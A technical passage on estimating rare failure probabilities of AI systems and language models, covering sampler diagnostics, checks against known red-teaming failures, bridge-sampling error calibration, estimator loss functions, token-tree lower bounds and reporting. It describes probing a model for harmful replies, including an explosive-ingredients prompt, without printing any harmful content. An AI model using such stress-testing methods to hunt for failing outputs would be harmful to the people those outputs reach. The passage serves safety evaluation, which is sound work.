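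The count is more useful when the tester makes it separately for each kind of failure. If one kind makes up half the final samples but all of those samples descend from one starting case, the estimate of its share of the total is very uncertain. A low count is a warning, but the estimate may still be sound because good moves can separate copies completely. The sampler can also miss a region even when the count is high, since many starting cases can lead to the same region.

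Acceptance rates and overlaps help locate the step where a run went wrong. An acceptance rate near zero means the copies rarely move, and a low overlap means the step was too long. The average acceptance rate can look normal even when one group of samples never moves, so the tester should also compute the rate for each kind of failure. The tester cannot use any of these numbers to detect a region that contains no samples.

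### Known failures and known answers

Testers often have examples of failures from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user reports or earlier versions of the system. They can start a chain from each example under the final tempered distribution. If a chain never leaves the kind of failure it started from, and the main run contains no samples of that kind, the main run has missed a region. With a language model, testers can compute the exact probability of a failing reply. If one known failure has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and the run's estimate of the total failure probability for the same prompt is 10⁻⁸, the estimate is too low.

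This check covers only known failures. Xu looks for unknown failure regions by starting many searches from scattered points, but if each search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a region, 1,000 searches will all miss it 37% of the time. In one test, 8 searches found four of the eight regions, and 32 searches found the same four, so the results looked complete even though half the regions were missing. Xu's method also needs second derivatives, so it does not apply directly to text.

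If testers know roughly where the failures lie, they can make the sampler keep cases heading toward each failure region. Kanjilal and Bect divide the input space into bins by direction and set the levels separately in each bin. With 500 samples per level, two well-chosen bins reduced the typical error in their example from a factor of 78 to a factor of 3. Two badly chosen bins, one of which contained the whole main failure region and half the minor one, left it at a factor of 76. A similar approach for a language model would be to run a separate estimate, with its own score, for each kind of harm. When testers don't know where the failures lie, they can use the method in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, which mixes a broad distribution into the proposal during training and penalises components that settle in the same place.

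A run can estimate the total failure probability correctly and still miss some kinds of failure. In Kanjilal and Bect's other example, which has four equally likely failure regions, subset simulation lost some of the regions without underestimating the total. The regions were mirror images, so the samples in the remaining ones gave the right ratios for all four. Anyone using the final samples to learn how the system fails would still have missed the failures in the lost regions.

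The last check is to run the same code on a problem with a known answer. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, warns that subset simulation depends on assumptions about the shape of the failure set that are not immediately obvious, and calls for ways to check them. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) reports relatively accurate results from 100 runs on a problem with an exact failure probability of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰. Kanjilal and Bect's two-region problem is a harder test, because subset simulation usually fails it. For language models, the probabilities of Yang and colleagues' token events can be computed independently. Such tests are good at exposing programming errors, but the real failure set may be more difficult than the one in the test problem.

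### How far to trust the stated error of a bridge estimate

The largest test of bridge sampling's error bars comes from Bayesian statistics, where normalising constants measure how well a model explains data. Micaletto and Vehtari bridged between each model's distribution and a normal distribution fitted to half of the samples from it. They repeated the estimate 1,000 times for each regression model, with 10 to 100 predictors, and 100 times for each of 42 other models, with up to 1,006 parameters. Their reference values were averages of 100 to 200 independent runs with more samples.

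When the calculated standard error of an estimate's logarithm was below 0.3, a factor of about 1.35, the 95% intervals contained the reference value 93% to 98% of the time. Above 0.3, the intervals became steadily less reliable, and when the standard error was near 1, they contained the reference value only 18% to 44% of the time.

The stated error has an upper limit, so it can be far too small when an estimate is poor. If a single sample carries all the weight in an average, the estimated relative variance of that average is only about 1. A bridge estimate divides one average by another, so its estimated relative variance is at most about 2. This gives a standard error of at most √(log 3), or 1.05, on the log scale. For one model, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.8 on the log scale, a factor of about 120, while the stated error was 1.0, a factor of 2.7. Micaletto and Vehtari could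 not obtain a reliable reference value for that model and left it out of the calibration results.

The stated errors were much more reliable with more samples. With the usual fitted normal distribution and 4,000 samples, the true error was more than twice the stated error for 11 of 40 models, and 50 times the stated error in the worst case. Most of the excess was bias, which a standard error does not measure. With 16,000 samples, the stated errors were about right for 38 of 41 models.

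A stated error below 0.3 is a sensible requirement for each step of a tempered run, but it is not sufficient for the whole product, since eleven independent steps with errors of 0.3 would give a combined error of about 1.0. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.3, the adaptive rule already keeps each step's theoretical error below about 0.07, so checking this requirement will rarely reveal a problem. Samples that have not separated and regions the run has missed are greater risks. Only one distribution in Micaletto and Vehtari's tests had strongly separated regions, and it had few dimensions, so the results offer little reassurance about either the 80% example or the two-region problem.

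### Scoring estimators when some return zero

To choose between methods, testers can run them on problems with known probabilities and average a loss, a number that grows with the error. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because the most common failures dominate it. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the estimate. The squared log error, (log₁₀(p̂/p))², treats ten times too high and ten times too low as equally bad. The Itakura–Saito loss,

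p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

penalises underestimates more. Both are infinite when p̂ = 0, a common result for methods that search for rare inputs. Earlier evaluations avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a tester estimating an unknown failure rate has no true probabilities to fit.

Parulekar and Liu's shifted-power Bregman loss stays finite at zero. With equal weight for common and rare events, it is

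p^(c−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^c dt, integrated from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and the exponent c sets the penalty for underestimating. At c = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give almost the same loss. Larger values of c penalise underestimates more, and c = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

The table compares three estimates of a true probability of 10⁻⁶, with ε = 10⁻⁹.

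| Estimate | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-power, c = 1.5 | Shifted-power, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1.40 | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 6.70 | 2.93 | 6.62 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 59.4 | 993 |

The choice of loss can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high and another's are always eight times too low. The second method has the lower squared log error (0.82 versus 1) but the higher Itakura–Saito loss (4.92 versus 1.40). The same reversal occurred when Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). GA-AMLS had the lower squared log error on all three models, but QLD did better under the Itakura–Saito loss and at c = 2.

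A loss that penalises underestimates is usually better for deciding whether to release a system, since an underestimate can lead to the release of a dangerous one. But the score for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. Raising ε from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ reduces the last entry in the table from 993 to 95. A comparison should therefore give the number of zero estimates separately from the average loss.

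### Guaranteed bounds as a fallback

If an estimate fails these checks, or there is no time to make them, a tester may still be able to bound the failure probability. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treat the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token, so the probability of an opening is the product of its token probabilities. If the judge flags two openings on separate branches, with probabilities 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, the failure probability is at least their sum, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

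The search favours openings that are likely under the model and whose internal representations resemble those of harmful replies. Nazeri and colleagues measure this resemblance by comparing the average representations of 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples. A poor comparison makes the search less productive but cannot make the bound false, because the bound is the sum of the probabilities of only the harmful branches that the search has found.

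In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, and the judge flagged any reply that contained one of three chemical names. The temperature was 0.6, and each token was chosen from the ten most likely. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, plain sampling found no failures and gave an upper bound of 0.047 on the failure probability, at 95% confidence. With the same budget, the tree search gave a lower bound of 7.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is smaller by a factor of about 600,000.

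The lower bound applies only to that prompt, those decoding settings and that judge. It is also valid only if a reply remains harmful once its opening is harmful. A list of forbidden words satisfies this condition, but a learned judge may flag an opening and then pass the complete reply. With such a judge, the tester should add up the probabilities of only the complete replies that the judge flags. The program must also count each branch only once. The published pseudocode for the last part of the search does not remove a harmful branch after counting it, so a literal implementation could count the same probability twice.

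Unbiased sampling methods offer another, weaker lower bound. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower bound on p, even if most runs miss the main region. There is no matching upper bound, because these methods can return values close to zero almost every time. A lower bound can disprove a claim that a system is safe, but supporting the claim requires an upper bound, either from plain sampling or from a method such as Deep-PrAE when its assumptions hold.

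### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to judge an estimated failure probability:

- **The base distribution:** the model version, the source of the prompts or simulated cases, and the decoding settings.
- **The definition of failure:** the score, the threshold, the judge and its version, and the results of any human audit of its verdicts.
- **The result of every independent run,** including zeros and outliers, along with the average and the method used to calculate the interval.
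- **The work done:** the number of samples, steps and moves, the total number of model and judge calls, and any tuning runs.
- **The results of the checks:** the comparison with plain sampling at each looser threshold, the number of distinct ancestors, the lowest acceptance rate and overlap, and the result on a problem with a known answer.
- **The kinds of failure found,** and any known kinds that the runs did not reach.
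- **The bounds:** the upper bound from plain sampling and, for a language model, the total probability of the failing replies found.

A short summary might read, "Ten runs gave estimates from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 9 × 10⁻⁷, averaging 4 × 10⁻⁷. One run found a kind of failure that the other nine missed. Three million plain samples contained no failures, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 10⁻⁶."
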